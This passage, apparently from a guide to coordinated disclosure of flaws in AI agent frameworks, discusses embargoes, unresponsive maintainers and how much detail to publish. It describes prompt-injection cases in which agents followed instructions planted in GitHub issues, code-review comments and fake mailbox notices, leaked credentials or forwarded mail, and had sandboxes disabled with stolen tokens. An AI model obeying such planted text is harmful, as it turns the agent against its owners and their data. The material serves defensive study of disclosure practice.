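The advisories linked to agents waited an average of 21.95 days for GitHub's review, compared with 19.45 days for other advisories from the same months. That difference could easily be chance. The average for July 2022 to August 2025 was longer, at 35 days, because of a few extremely slow cases. The typical wait in that period was about a day or less.

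None of these times shows how quickly the maintainers wrote a fix, because they write it in private before the researchers' measurements begin. Anthropic defends its 30-day deadline partly by arguing that models now help write fixes. The study shows that models do help, but it can't show whether maintainers finish sooner as a result or whether the fixes are better.

### Signs that a fix or announcement has gone wrong

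A silent fix is one that maintainers release without telling users that it repairs a security flaw. People on older versions then have no particular reason to update, while anyone who compares the two versions can find the flaw. The reporter is often the first to notice, when an attack stops working in the new version and no advisory has appeared. In Gong's case, the commit message described the change only as narrowing the default folders for attachments. A reporter who suspects a silent fix can ask the maintainers which version contains the fix and when they will publish the advisory.

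Sometimes the announcement comes late. GCVE's *CVE-2026-53856* (2026) describes an OpenClaw flaw that was fixed in version 2026.4.24 and made public on 28 May. OpenClaw's version numbers roughly follow the calendar, so the fix was probably available for about a month before users learned why they needed it.

The opposite mistake is to publish the advisory before the fixed version is available. This can happen by accident because maintainers often write the advisory while preparing the release. In the "sort" advisory, OSV preserves a note that the maintainers had filled in the fixed version's number in advance. Publishing such a draft too early sends users to a version that doesn't exist. Maintainers can catch this by checking that the fixed version is in the package registry just before they publish. If no complete fix is possible, OpenSSF recommends publishing anyway and documenting ways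 for users to protect themselves.

An incomplete patch can leave another route to the same flaw open. Steinberger described an example in April 2026, in kykeonaut's Hacker News thread *OpenClaw privilege escalation vulnerability*. When a new device asks to connect to a Gateway, someone has to approve it, and OpenClaw should check that this person has the authority to do so. An earlier fix made the Gateway's main approval route pass the person's permissions to the check. A chat command used the same check without passing them, and the check allowed the request when the permissions were missing. Someone who already had limited access to the Gateway could use this to gain more. Steinberger stressed that a random Telegram or Discord message could not exploit the flaw.

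A partial patch can be reasonable if the maintainers know that it is partial. When a deadline is close, OpenSSF prefers releasing a fix that makes the attack much harder over releasing no fix, as long as the advisory explains what remains exposed and the maintainers keep working on the rest. The OpenClaw patch was more dangerous because users who installed it had reason to think the problem was solved.

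Reviewers can look for patches that change only one caller of a shared function. They can list every route to that function, test each one and ask the reporter to try the attack again before the release. The shared check should also refuse any request without permissions attached. If OpenClaw's check had worked that way, the forgotten chat command would have stopped working, and somebody would have reported it as an ordinary bug.

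## When maintainers do not answer, refuse, or are many

Sometimes nobody replies to a private report, or the maintainers say the reported behavior is intended. If a flaw affects dozens of projects, the reporter has to decide whom to tell and when.

### When nobody replies

The maintainers may be on holiday or may have missed the notification, so the first reminder should be short and polite. After that, the reporter needs a timetable. OpenSSF suggests whom to contact but not when. For a severe flaw with a 30-day deadline, this is a reasonable pace:

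1. **Day 0:** Send the report through the project's own channel and state the publication date.
2. **Day 7:** Send a reminder there, and a short message by a second route, such as the security email address if the report went through GitHub's form.
3. **Day 10:** Contact another maintainer, or the company or foundation behind the project. A public note can say that a private report is waiting, without describing it.
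4. **Day 15:** Take the report to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
5. **Day 30:** Publish, with advice on how users can protect themselves. OpenSSF recommends having a CVE number ready even when no fix exists.

Under its 2027 policy, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator if a maintainer hasn't responded within 15 days, but it still publishes when the original deadline expires. For a serious flaw, that leaves the coordinator about two weeks. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days, so a reporter with a shorter deadline should mention it when handing over the case.

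A coordinator may have contacts that a stranger lacks, and maintainers may take its email more seriously, but it can't make volunteers write a fix. If maintainers have abandoned a project, the most useful thing anyone can publish is advice to stop using it.

### The Cline case

Cline is an open-source coding assistant whose makers claim five million installations. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added an AI agent to sort new issues on GitHub. The agent could run shell commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue for it to read. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains how an attacker could put instructions in an issue's title, take over the agent, and plant files in a storage area that Cline's nightly release process also used. The attacker would then be able to steal the release process's tokens for publishing new versions of Cline.

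The dates below come from Khan, from Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), and from Bargury's outside investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private form and by email |
| 8 January | Khan emails a Cline developer and gets no reply |
| 18 January | Khan messages Cline's chief executive and gets no reply |
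| 28 January | An unknown person opens an issue with a malicious title in Cline's repository |
| 31 January to 3 February | The nightly release process fails in ways that suggest tampering |
| 7 February | Khan emails again and receives only a ticket number |
| 9 February | Khan publishes, and Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they have working Cline credentials, and he warns Cline |
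| 11 February | Cline replies that it has replaced all its credentials |
| 17 February | Someone uses an old token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool |

The unauthorised version installed OpenClaw on users' machines and stayed available for about eight hours. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline describes the effect on users as low. Bargury reasonably objects to the low severity rating, because the same token could have delivered malware.

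Khan blames Cline for not watching its security inbox. The company accepts that it left his report unaddressed until he published, and told him that its response time had been "unacceptable". Cline says the exposed token still worked because somebody deleted the wrong one on 9 February. That person then checked a management page, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. Cline now requires staff to test that old credentials have stopped working, and it has promised a formal process with response times.

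The attack came eight days after publication, but Bargury found evidence that publication did not cause it. The malicious issue of 28 January appeared 12 days before Khan's article and reused wording from a copy of Cline's repository where Khan had been testing the attack. Khan confirmed to Bargury that this copy had been public "until recently". Bargury thinks the attacker was watching Khan's activity on GitHub and stole the token before the article came out. The attacker's scripts are gone, so the connection between the January issue and the February release is an inference, but it fits the failures Khan saw in between.

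Both sides therefore contributed. Cline had 27 days to remove the agent before the malicious issue appeared. Khan kept the report private but tested the attack where anyone could see it. People who test a flaw on GitHub should use a private repository. His timeline also doesn't mention a coordinator. Under Anthropic's rule he would have gone to one on 16 January, 12 days before the malicious issue, though nobody can know whether a coordinator would have reached Cline.

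Khan published after 39 days rather than the traditional 90. This was defensible because he had already seen signs that someone was using the flaw, and four rounds of private messages had failed. Cline's maintainers then removed the vulnerable agent in half an hour but took another eight days to revoke the stolen token, so reporters shouldn't assume that a fast public response is a complete one.

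### The Month of AI Bugs

Cline had left reports unanswered before Khan's. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported several flaws on 29 May 2025. After 35 days he opened a public issue saying that nobody was looking at security reports. The maintainers closed it the same day and still did not discuss the flaws with him.

Rehberger published one of them that August in a series of 29 posts, nearly all about flaws in AI agents. Every coding agent he had reviewed was vulnerable, according to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025). Many companies fixed the flaws quickly, some within days. Others ignored his reports for months, and a few stopped replying.

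The first three rows of the next table come from Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*, *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* (2025) and *Cline*. The fourth, from a different reporter, is in HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025). All four products are coding agents.

| Product | Reported in 2025 | Response | Published | Time open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 13 March | Acknowledged after two reminders, then silence | 10 August | 150 days |
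| Devin | 6 April | Acknowledged within days, then silence about a fix | 7 August | 123 days |
| Cline | 29 May | Closed the public reminder, no discussion | Late August | Over 90 days |
| Windsurf | 1 August | None | 17 October | 77 days |

OpenHands and Devin's maker both acknowledged the reports, so an acknowledgement is weak evidence that a fix is coming. A reporter should ask for a fix date in the first reply and treat further silence as if the maintainer had never responded.

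These cases, which went badly, aren't typical of the series. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists two flaws in Amp Code, another agent, as fixed. Rehberger also waited longer than he had to before publishing. The OpenHands report passed 90 days in June, but he asked again, gave notice in July and published in August with the rest of the series.

Willison (2025) read the first half of the series and noted in *The Summer of Johann* that fixing most of the unfixed flaws would make the tools much less useful. The ability to browse any website and run any command helps an agent's owner, but it also helps anyone who hijacks the agent. This suggests that some maintainers who did not answer were refusing to fix the flaws without saying so.

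A dispute over Cursor, the AI code editor, followed that course. The security company Mindgard told Cursor in December 2025 that opening a malicious code repository could run an attacker's program without a click. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026) complains that Cursor answered publicly only after Mindgard released the details, more than six months after the report. By Mindgard's account, Cursor then said it shares responsibility for the problem with users. Mindgard replies that software should never run code silently just because someone opened a folder.

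### When a project calls the behaviour intended

A refusal is more useful to a reporter than silence because the reporter can check the reason for it. If the maintainers haven't given a reason, the reporter should ask for one. OpenSSF also suggests asking whether someone with expertise in the area looked at the report and which parts were unclear.

If the maintainers misunderstood the report, a shorter one that shows which guarantee in their trust model the vulnerability breaks may be enough. If the trust model includes no such guarantee, the reporter can ask for something smaller than an advisory, such as a safer default or a warning in the documentation.

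The reporter can also check products built on the software. Behaviour that is harmless in a library may be a clear vulnerability in an application that exposes it to strangers, and the application's maintainers can fix it without help from the library's maintainers.

Publication is the last option, and a refusal makes it easier to justify. Maintainers who say there is no vulnerability have little basis for asking anyone to keep it secret. But if they are wrong, publication reveals an unfixed flaw to attackers. The reporter should tell the maintainers the publication date, warn the developers of affected applications before then, and quote the refusal accurately so that readers can judge it.

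### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

Reporters tried most of these options in the largest such dispute of 2026, which concerned the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. Anthropic created MCP in late 2024 and donated it to a Linux Foundation body a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*.

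An MCP server is a program that offers tools to a model. In STDIO mode, an application starts the server on its own machine by running a command from its settings, so anyone who can change the settings can run any command. On a personal laptop, that person is normally the owner. But the security company OX Security found web applications where a visitor could enter these settings without logging in and take over the machine hosting the application.

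OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* argues that the fault is in MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that developers use to support the standard. OX repeatedly asked Anthropic to make the SDKs start only either servers declared in a manifest or commands on an allowlist. The existing design relies on each developer to notice the danger, but one change to the SDKs would protect every product that adopted the new version.

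Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". OX adds that Anthropic considers STDIO a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking user input. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that only OX reports this longer explanation, and that the only word on record from Anthropic is "expected".

The security page of the Model Context Protocol project gives a fuller version of the argument. An application and the server it starts may have the same privileges, and starting a malicious server already lets it run code. The SDK does not protect either one from the other, and the project says that STDIO "is not a sandbox". Flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* collects similar answers that other projects gave OX. LangChain replied that application authors must validate untrusted input. The maintainers of FastMCP, a library for building MCP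 servers, did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability, and Cursor noted that its users have to approve changes to the settings.

Anthropic has the better argument about the SDK. The function is meant to start local programs, and it gives nobody unintended power unless an application lets a stranger choose the program. OX's own findings also weaken its case for an allowlist, because OX bypassed the one in Upsonic, an agent framework, by passing extra options to a permitted command. A manifest would be harder to bypass, but only if strangers couldn't edit it.

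OX has the better argument about the result. When many teams make the same mistake with the same library, its maintainers can prevent more of those mistakes than anyone else, even if each one belongs to an application. The US National Security Agency also took the problem seriously, but its *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) concluded that implementations have to enforce secure defaults, which is closer to Anthropic's view of who should do the work.

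The 150 million downloads OX reports include many copies of the software that never take settings from a stranger. OX found about 7,000 servers open to the public and estimates that there are up to 200,000 vulnerable installations in all.

OX achieved more by reporting to the applications than by arguing with Anthropic. It made over 30 private reports and lists ten products with CVE entries, three of which (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT) were patched when it published. OX says it told Anthropic that it intended to publish and Anthropic did not object. flyingpenguin, a blog that is highly critical of Anthropic, reports that Anthropic changed its security policy after OX's first report to advise caution with STDIO. OX had asked for much more, but the change at least informs developers who read the policy about the risk.

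### Why one flaw appears in many frameworks

The same flaw can appear in several projects because they share a library or because their teams implemented the same standard in the same way. In either case, Model Context Protocol maintainers who receive a report about one SDK check whether the others have the same flaw, and they try to release all the fixes and advisories together.

Agent frameworks also share a design in which a model reads text from strangers and can use tools. Cline's issue-sorting agent had this weakness, and so did tools from much larger companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes how a researcher named Guan put instructions in the titles and comments of code changes. Anthropic's code-review agent followed them and posted its own credentials in a public comment. The same approach worked on agents from Google and Microsoft.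 All three companies paid Guan but did not publicize the flaws, so projects with similar agents had no advisory to learn from.

When a flaw is in shared code, one team can write the fix for everyone else to install, but a flaw in a shared design needs a separate fix in each project. Those fixes will be finished on different days, so the first release can expose the other projects' users unless the projects agree on a common date.

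### Why each added party makes a leak likelier

A shared disclosure date only works if everyone keeps the details secret until then. In a discussion of embargoes archived by Openwall (2026), one participant advised assuming that anyone who receives the details may leak them. The participant considered AI tools an even greater risk because some can read files without the user's approval.

If each party independently has a chance *q* of leaking during the embargo, the chance that at least one of *n* parties leaks is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

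| Chance that each party leaks | 2 parties | 10 parties | 67 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 49% |
| 2% | 4% | 18% | 74% |
| 5% | 10% | 40% | 97% |

These rates are invented, but a large group can't keep a secret well even if each party is very reliable. A longer embargo also raises the risk. If the 1% applies to a 30-day embargo, 67 parties have about a 15% chance of a leak over seven days and an 87% chance over 90 days. Independent rediscovery adds to all of these figures.

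The same assumptions help decide which projects to tell. Suppose a leak leaves all users unprotected, and a project that isn't told has no fix ready on publication day. If the projects already in the embargo cover a share *S* of users, adding a project with a share *s* and a probability *q* of leaking protects more people on average only if *s* is greater than *qS*/(1 − *q*). If *S* is 90% and *q* is 1%, the new project must have more than about 0.9% of all users.

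That rule would leave out the smallest projects, which seems unfair to their users. The reporter can solve most of this by telling those projects later. A project told two days before publication has a fifteenth as long to leak the flaw as one told 30 days before, so the share it needs falls to about 0.06%. Two days may be too short to write a fix, but it's enough to prepare a warning or switch off a feature.

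Some maintainers would rather drop the secrecy. In the mailing-list discussion that Perez joined, Jeremy Stanley wrote that he was tempted to assume others could easily find any flaw found with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. Another participant replied that the Linux kernel's developers and the makers of three DNS servers, which translate website names into addresses, seemed to agree. Dropping embargoes saves the work of keeping dozens of teams to one date, but it leaves the slowest team's users waiting longest for a fix to a publicly known flaw.

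Anthropic takes the opposite position for flaws that affect many projects at once. It aims to tell every affected party, and to give each maintainer the information and support needed to respond, before the finding becomes public. Its policy doesn't cover what happens if half of those maintainers never reply.

### Sixty-seven vendors and one kind of email

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) faced that problem in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*. They found that a single message could manipulate agents that read and send email. The message imitated a technical notice, such as a warning that the mailbox was full, and presented the harmful action as the fix. Agents often refuse ordinary prompt injection, which tells them to do something harmful without this disguise. An agent that followed the fake notice might delete messages or forward private ones to the attacker.

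In 480 controlled trials the method succeeded 353 times, or 74%, while older methods succeeded in 5% to 8%. The researchers also hijacked all 63 email applications they tested, needing fewer than two attempts on average.

They reported the problem to 67 vendors. Twenty-two formally acknowledged the risk, including the makers of all four major frameworks in the study, and the reports led to 16 CVE numbers. The other 45 gave no formal acknowledgement, though some may have replied in other ways or fixed the problem without saying so.

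Despite the acknowledgements, existing email applications were still exposed to the attack when Wu and colleagues published. They had built a defence that blocked it effectively by having the agent check whether the mailbox really has the reported problem before acting on it, but the existing applications did not make that check.

Waiting for all 67 would have meant waiting indefinitely. A long embargo would also have been hard to keep. If each of 67 parties has only a 1% chance of leaking, there is an even chance of a leak overall, as the table shows. For a weakness in a shared design, it is more realistic to tell everyone at once, set one fairly short deadline, and supply a defence that each vendor can adapt. The four frameworks deserve the most attention before the deadline, because a fix there can reach many applications.

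### What FLARE-AI and Vultron would add

A reporter notifying 67 vendors has to find a channel for each and often fill in a different form each time. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only eight of the systems coordinated with other organisations. Recipients don't pass reports on by default, so an affected company that the reporter misses may not learn of the flaw.

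FLARE-AI, the common form that Longpre and colleagues designed, lets a reporter describe the flaw once and send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. It has six required questions and adds others depending on the answers. Its reports use a standard machine-readable format, which should make them faster to sort. A reporter who doesn't want the system to store or send anything can download the finished report and deliver it themselves.

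This would save a lot of typing but make it easy to tell too many people too soon. A reporter with an unfixed flaw should choose recipients as carefully as before, and wait until after publication to use public databases.

Vultron deals with what happens after the reports arrive. Allen Householder of CERT/CC proposed it in *Designing Vultron* (2022) as a protocol, a set of states and messages that different organisations' case-tracking software could share. It tracks these things separately:

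- **Each party's handling of the report:** whether it has received the report, judged it valid, accepted or postponed the work, or closed the case.
- **The embargo:** whether someone has proposed one, whether it is in force or under revision, and whether it has ended.
- **The flaw itself:** whether the vendor knows, a fix is ready and users have installed it, and whether the public knows, an exploit is public or attacks have begun.

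Suppose ten frameworks share a flaw, and their maintainers have agreed to publish on the 30th. On the 12th, one team sees an attack that exploits it. Without a shared system, that team has to work out whom to email, and some of the others may keep the flaw secret for days after secrecy has stopped protecting anyone. With Vultron, the team's software would send a message that attacks have begun, and every other party would know that the embargo should end. Similar messages could report that a fix is ready or that someone wants a different date.

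The two proposals could be used together, with FLARE-AI delivering the first report and Vultron coordinating the recipients afterwards. Both depend on adoption, and a project with two volunteers is unlikely to install case-tracking software for one report, so GitHub or a coordinator would probably have to run it for them. Maintainers may also leave a report unread even if it is in a standard format, so a reporter would need the same deadline for silent vendors as before.

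## How much technical detail to publish, and when

A reporter can publish anything from a notice that a flaw exists to a program that takes over the machine of anyone who hasn't updated. There are several levels of detail in between, and the reporter can release more in stages. AI models now let attackers start from less detail than they used to need, and organisations disagree about whether withholding detail still helps once a fix is out.

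### Six levels of detail

The examples in the table come from Porter, the invented framework whose guests could read the owner's files. Each level also includes the detail in the levels above it, and the columns about attackers are rough estimates.

| What the reporter publishes | What defenders gain | What attackers gain if they need an expert | What attackers gain if they have a capable model |
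|---|---|---|---|
| **Existence:** Porter 2.4.1 has a serious flaw | Owners can update, or stop using Porter | Very little, since the search could take weeks | A reason to scan Porter, which may be enough |
| **Type:** a guest can read the owner's files | Owners can judge the danger and stop inviting guests | A narrower search | Often enough to find the flaw in a small program |
| **Component:** the fault is in the code that stores file permissions | Owners can watch or switch off that feature | A few files to study, perhaps for days | A few files to study, perhaps for minutes |
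| **Root cause:** Porter stores permissions under a name that guests can change | Other developers can look for the same mistake, and reviewers can judge the fix | Most of the research, though not the attack itself | Usually enough to write an attack |
| **Proof of concept:** steps that let a guest open a test file | Anyone can check that the fix works, and security companies can test their detection tools | A working attack to adapt | Certainty that the attack works, and a little time |
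| **Ready exploit:** a program that empties the owner's folders on any Porter installation with guests | A realistic test of their other protections | An attack that needs no skill | An attack that needs no skill and no model |

When writing an attack took an expert, a reporter could explain the root cause and still stop most attackers by withholding the proof of concept. This works less well now. The people who attacked Langflow and marimo wrote their attacks using only the advisories.

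In open-source software, a fix reveals the vulnerable component and usually the root cause. Leaving these details out of the advisory helps only if attackers overlook the fix, which is unlikely because tools can check every code change for signs of a security repair. It also makes developers of similar frameworks less likely to find the same mistake in their own code. So once a fix is out, maintainers may as well explain the cause. If a deadline expires without a fix, no patch has revealed the cause, so there is a better case for publishing only the type of flaw and how owners can protect themselves.

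Maintainers can also publish a proof of concept by accident. They normally add an automated test with a fix to make sure the flaw doesn't return, and the test may contain the input that triggers the flaw. They can keep that test private until the full details are public.

A proof of concept and a ready exploit are both working code, but the exploit can do much more harm. Porter's reporter can show the flaw by opening a dummy file with two test accounts. A program that finds other people's installations and copies their passwords adds almost nothing to that evidence. The reporter can also send the proof of concept privately to companies that make detection tools, which gives them most of the benefit of publication without giving everyone else the code.

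### The wait between the fix and the details

Once a patch is available, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, so users have time to install the patch. It may publish sooner if the details are already public or would help defenders stop attacks in progress. It may wait longer if the patch is unusually hard to install or the software is unusually widespread.

Project Zero had the same 30-day wait until November 2026. Silvanovich calls the wait meaningless now that attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, and argues that it can harm users by creating "a false sense of secrecy". A company that believes the details are still secret may not hurry to get the patch to its customers. Project Zero wants vendors to deliver patches faster or protect users in some other way in the meantime.

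If Porter's maintainers release a fix on 21 March 2027 for the flaw reported on 1 March, Anthropic would publish the full details around 20 April, as Project Zero would have done under its old rule. Under its new rule, Project Zero would publish them on 30 April, so abolishing the wait after a fix delays publication by ten days in this case.

The next table shows how many days Porter's users would have to install the fix before the full details came out.

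| When the fix comes out | Anthropic | Project Zero's 60-day rule | Project Zero's 30-day rule, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | 30 days | 55 days | 25 days |
| Day 20 | 30 days | 40 days | 10 days |
| Day 29 | 30 days | 31 days | 1 day |
| Day 44, after an extension from Anthropic | 30 days | 16 days | None, because the details come out 14 days before the fix |

Project Zero's rule rewards maintainers for working quickly, since each day they save gives their users another day to install the fix before the details are published. Anthropic's rule protects users equally well however long the fix takes, which seems fairer because users have no influence over the repair.

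The rules also differ when a fix is incomplete. Silvanovich explains that Project Zero will still track whether a flaw has been fixed and will say so if it hasn't, but won't change the publication date. Vendors increasingly respond with temporary measures, such as switching off the faulty code, which makes it harder to say whether a flaw is fixed. A vendor therefore can't delay publication by arguing over whether the flaw is fixed, but its users may still be exposed when the details are published.

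Neither company gives figures for how many attacks a 30-day wait prevents. It probably does little against professional attackers who study patches. It may do more against people who copy exploits they find online, and many people who run agent frameworks take weeks to update. Delaying the proof of concept is therefore worthwhile, as long as the maintainers tell users to assume that attacks could start on the day of the release.

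### OpenClaw's malicious-link flaw

CVE-2026-25253, which let a malicious link take over an OpenClaw assistant, is an example of a flaw whose details were mostly published immediately. Two security companies found it independently, both using AI. *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026) describes how Ethiack's automated hacking agent attacked a running copy of OpenClaw and confirmed the flaw after an hour and 44 minutes.

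The other company, depthfirst, published its account as *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026). Its AI system flagged the flaw in OpenClaw's source code, and its researcher Mav Levin combined it with a second weakness to build a complete attack. Levin then learned that someone else had reported the same bug. depthfirst doesn't say when it sent its own report, so readers can't tell from its account how far apart the two discoveries were.

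Published accounts disagree about the dates. University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* puts public disclosure on 3 February 2026, for example, while Snyk's *Credential Exposure Affecting openclaw package, versions &lt;2026.1.29-beta.1* (2026) gives 30 January. The reporters' own pages, the release feed of OpenClaw (2026) and the vulnerability databases give this sequence:

| Date and time (UTC) | What happened |
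|---|---|
| 26 January, 18:02 | Ethiack reports the flaw to OpenClaw's maintainers |
| 27 January, 17:12 | Ethiack submits a fix, as requested |
| 28 January, 21:32 | The fix is in OpenClaw's main code |
| 29 January | Date on Ethiack's write-up, which links to a working exploit |
| 30 January, 05:24 | OpenClaw releases version 2026.1.29, which contains the fix |
| 1 February | depthfirst publishes its full write-up |
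| 1 February, 22:34 | MITRE publishes the CVE record |
| 2 February, 23:41 | GitHub publishes its reviewed copy of the maintainers' advisory |

Some of the confusion has simple causes. The version number suggests a release on 29 January, but the feed dates it to early on the 30th. GitHub's database also had two entries. OSV's *GHSA-r2c6-8jc8-g32w* (2026) records that one appeared on 2 February at 00:30 and that GitHub withdrew it as a duplicate about 20 hours later. The Hacker News (2026) credited only Levin with the discovery, whereas Snyk credits both Levin and André Baptista of Ethiack.

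Ethiack's write-up seems to have come out before the release, but Ethiack must have edited the page later, because it mentions a CVE number that MITRE reserved only on 1 February (GCVE, 2026). Ethiack could have added the link to the exploit later too. Snyk also lists a test version, 2026.1.29-beta.1, as fixed, so some people may have been able to install the fix before the main release.

OpenClaw's ordinary users had the least information. The notes for version 2026.1.29 list more than a hundred changes, six of them marked "Security", but none describes this flaw. Users who relied on the notes did not know that a public exploit existed for the version they were running. Anyone watching the code could have read the fix almost 32 hours before the release.

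Ethiack could have waited for the release with almost no downside, since the maintainers had already repaired the code. It could also have explained the flaw but withheld the exploit. Anthropic's 30-day wait, counted from the release, would have ended on 1 March. Project Zero's 60-day period, counted from Ethiack's report, would have ended on 27 March.

The write-ups did help defenders. The stolen token let the attacker switch off OpenClaw's sandbox and command approvals. Levin told The Hacker News that users might wrongly expect these protections to stop the attack, because they were designed to contain a manipulated model. depthfirst also told owners to replace their tokens if they suspected a leak, because updating doesn't invalidate a token that someone has already copied.

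SonicWall's *From Token Theft to Full System Takeover* describes how the security company used the technical details. SonicWall tested the attack with a publicly available exploit, released a detection rule to its customers, and compared the fixes. Version 2026.1.29 made the owner confirm any change of Gateway address, and later updates made the Gateway check which website a connection came from.

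That second check matters because Levin's attack had also exploited its absence. depthfirst therefore published a weakness that the first fix had not removed, although the confirmation step already made the attack much harder. Publishing it also let outsiders see that more work was needed, but it isn't clear whether this prompted the later updates.

OpenClaw's advisory was much less detailed. According to OSV, it gives the component, the root cause and the damage, but no attack code. An owner could decide what to do from that text alone, and so could a capable attacker with a model, but the advisory leaves out the work that made Levin's version so damaging. According to depthfirst, the simplest attack could not reach an assistant running only on the owner's machine, get past the safeguards or run arbitrary commands. The full write-up explained how to overcome all three limits.

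The University of Toronto's notice reports no confirmed widespread exploitation, but it dates from soon after publication. By 11 October, GCVE's page listed a 24% chance that the flaw would be exploited within 30 days, higher than for about 98% of flaws. That estimate comes from EPSS, a forecasting system that counts public exploit code as a warning sign, so it can't show whether the write-ups caused any attacks.

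### What research papers leave out

Withholding detail is also a problem in academic papers, because other researchers are supposed to be able to repeat the work. Two papers on AI systems withhold different things.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) studies malicious text that spreads from one agent to another. An agent reads the text, saves it or a paraphrase in a file it will reread later, and eventually passes it on. Zha and Wang tested this on three open-source frameworks, which they call A, B and C. They notified all the maintainers before publishing. They are withholding the frameworks' names and versions, the file locations, the attack text and the scripts until mitigations are available or an agreed date arrives.

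Zha and Wang do publish the type of flaw, their method, summary results and a defence. The defence marks outside content, keeps marked files away from a model that still has powerful tools, and restricts what the model can do after it reads anything untrusted. They prove that this stops the worm if the framework controls every relevant read and action and always keeps track of the marks. Anyone can check the proof without knowing which frameworks they tested, and any framework's maintainers can build the defence.

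Zha and Wang found 31 places where the three frameworks stored text that could carry the attack. They report that models followed this text more often when the framework loaded it as part of the user's message than as part of the system prompt. But they describe the rates only as "high" and "lower" and leave the measurements for a later version, so readers can't tell whether the difference is large enough to guide a repair.

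Leaving the frameworks unnamed also has limited value. The paper gives the three criteria Zha and Wang used to choose frameworks and describes how their analysis works, so an attacker with a good model could try the same approach on every popular framework that meets the criteria. And owners can't find out whether their own assistant is affected.

*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025), by contrast, names the four models that Schwarz tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The paper covers 41 ways language models can turn harmless-looking input into risky output. Where a model produced something close to a usable attack, Schwarz replaced the system calls, file paths and credential locations with placeholders but kept the steps in order. In 2025 this made the attacks much less useful to an unskilled attacker, but a current model could probably fill in many of the blanks.

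Schwarz divides the underlying material into two sets:

- **Public:** the test procedure, cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules, summary figures and notes on what was removed.
- **Restricted:** complete transcripts, available to the affected companies for repairs and to peer reviewers under confidentiality.

This arrangement lets the companies test their fixes against the real attacks, and lets at least a few outsiders compare the paper with its data. Other researchers can try the cleaned-up prompts, but a different result wouldn't prove much, because the missing details might explain it. The companies may also have changed their models since Schwarz ran the tests in August and September 2025.

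### How a commitment allows a later check

Schwarz also offers a cryptographic commitment to the restricted set. The commitment is a short code tied to the contents of a file. It doesn't reveal those contents, but it lets anyone who sees the file later confirm that it hasn't been changed.

The paper doesn't specify a method, but the usual one relies on a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a number 256 bits long. The same file always produces the same number. Changing a single character produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same number. A researcher can use it like this:

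1. Put the withheld material in one file, *m*, and choose a random 256-bit number, *r*.
2. Calculate *c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*), the hash of *r* followed by *m*.
3. Publish *c* somewhere with a reliable date, and keep *r* and *m* secret.
4. When secrecy is no longer necessary, release *r* and *m*. Anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the answer with *c*.

The random number *r* prevents an attacker from guessing the hashed text. If a reporter hashed only a short sentence naming a framework and a type of flaw, and there were 500 frameworks and 100 types, an attacker could hash all 50,000 combinations in under a second and see which one matched. Adding *r* makes this infeasible, because the attacker would also have to guess *r*.

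A commitment proves that the material existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the material is true, because a researcher can commit to an invented transcript. A researcher could also commit to several contradictory results and later reveal only the one that turned out well. To prevent this, the researcher can number the commitments and publish the whole list. Committing to each experiment separately also lets the researcher release one result without exposing the others.

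Schwarz offers the commitment to reviewers and affected companies instead of printing it in the paper. Those recipients can confirm that they all received the same data, but a member of the public who sees the archive later would have no independent commitment to check it against. Printing a SHA-256 hash, which is only 64 characters long, would have solved this.

Commitments can help with ordinary vulnerability reports too. If depthfirst had published one when it found the OpenClaw flaw, it could later have proved when it had found the flaw, without revealing anything about it in the meantime.

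### What withholding costs

Until the researchers release their material, outsiders can't check the main results, so honest mistakes as well as exaggeration can go unnoticed. OpenClaw's maintainers could object publicly to the setup in *Agents of Chaos*, and readers could compare their complaint with the paper. The maintainers of Framework A can't easily object in public, because doing so would identify them.

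Sharing withheld details with a few people allows some checking, but those people aren't always the best critics. Peer reviewers rarely have time to rerun a large experiment, and an affected company may prefer a result that makes its product look safe. Researchers could give the full material to an independent laboratory and let it publish whether it got the same result. One or two laboratories would be enough, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

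Zha and Wang promise to release more once mitigations are available or at an agreed date, but give no final date. Some projects consider prompt injection expected behaviour and may never produce a mitigation or agree to a date. A fixed date, with extensions for maintainers who are still working on a repair, would prevent one unresponsive project from delaying release of the evidence indefinitely.

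## What public forums allow: rules on detail and hype

The same text can be acceptable in one forum but not in another, so a reporter who has decided how much to publish still has to choose where to post it. A project's issue tracker is for getting software repaired, and maintainers usually direct reports of unfixed flaws to a private channel. Moderators of a security mailing list may reject a post that has too little technical detail, because the list is meant to spread technical knowledge.

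### Project trackers and chat servers

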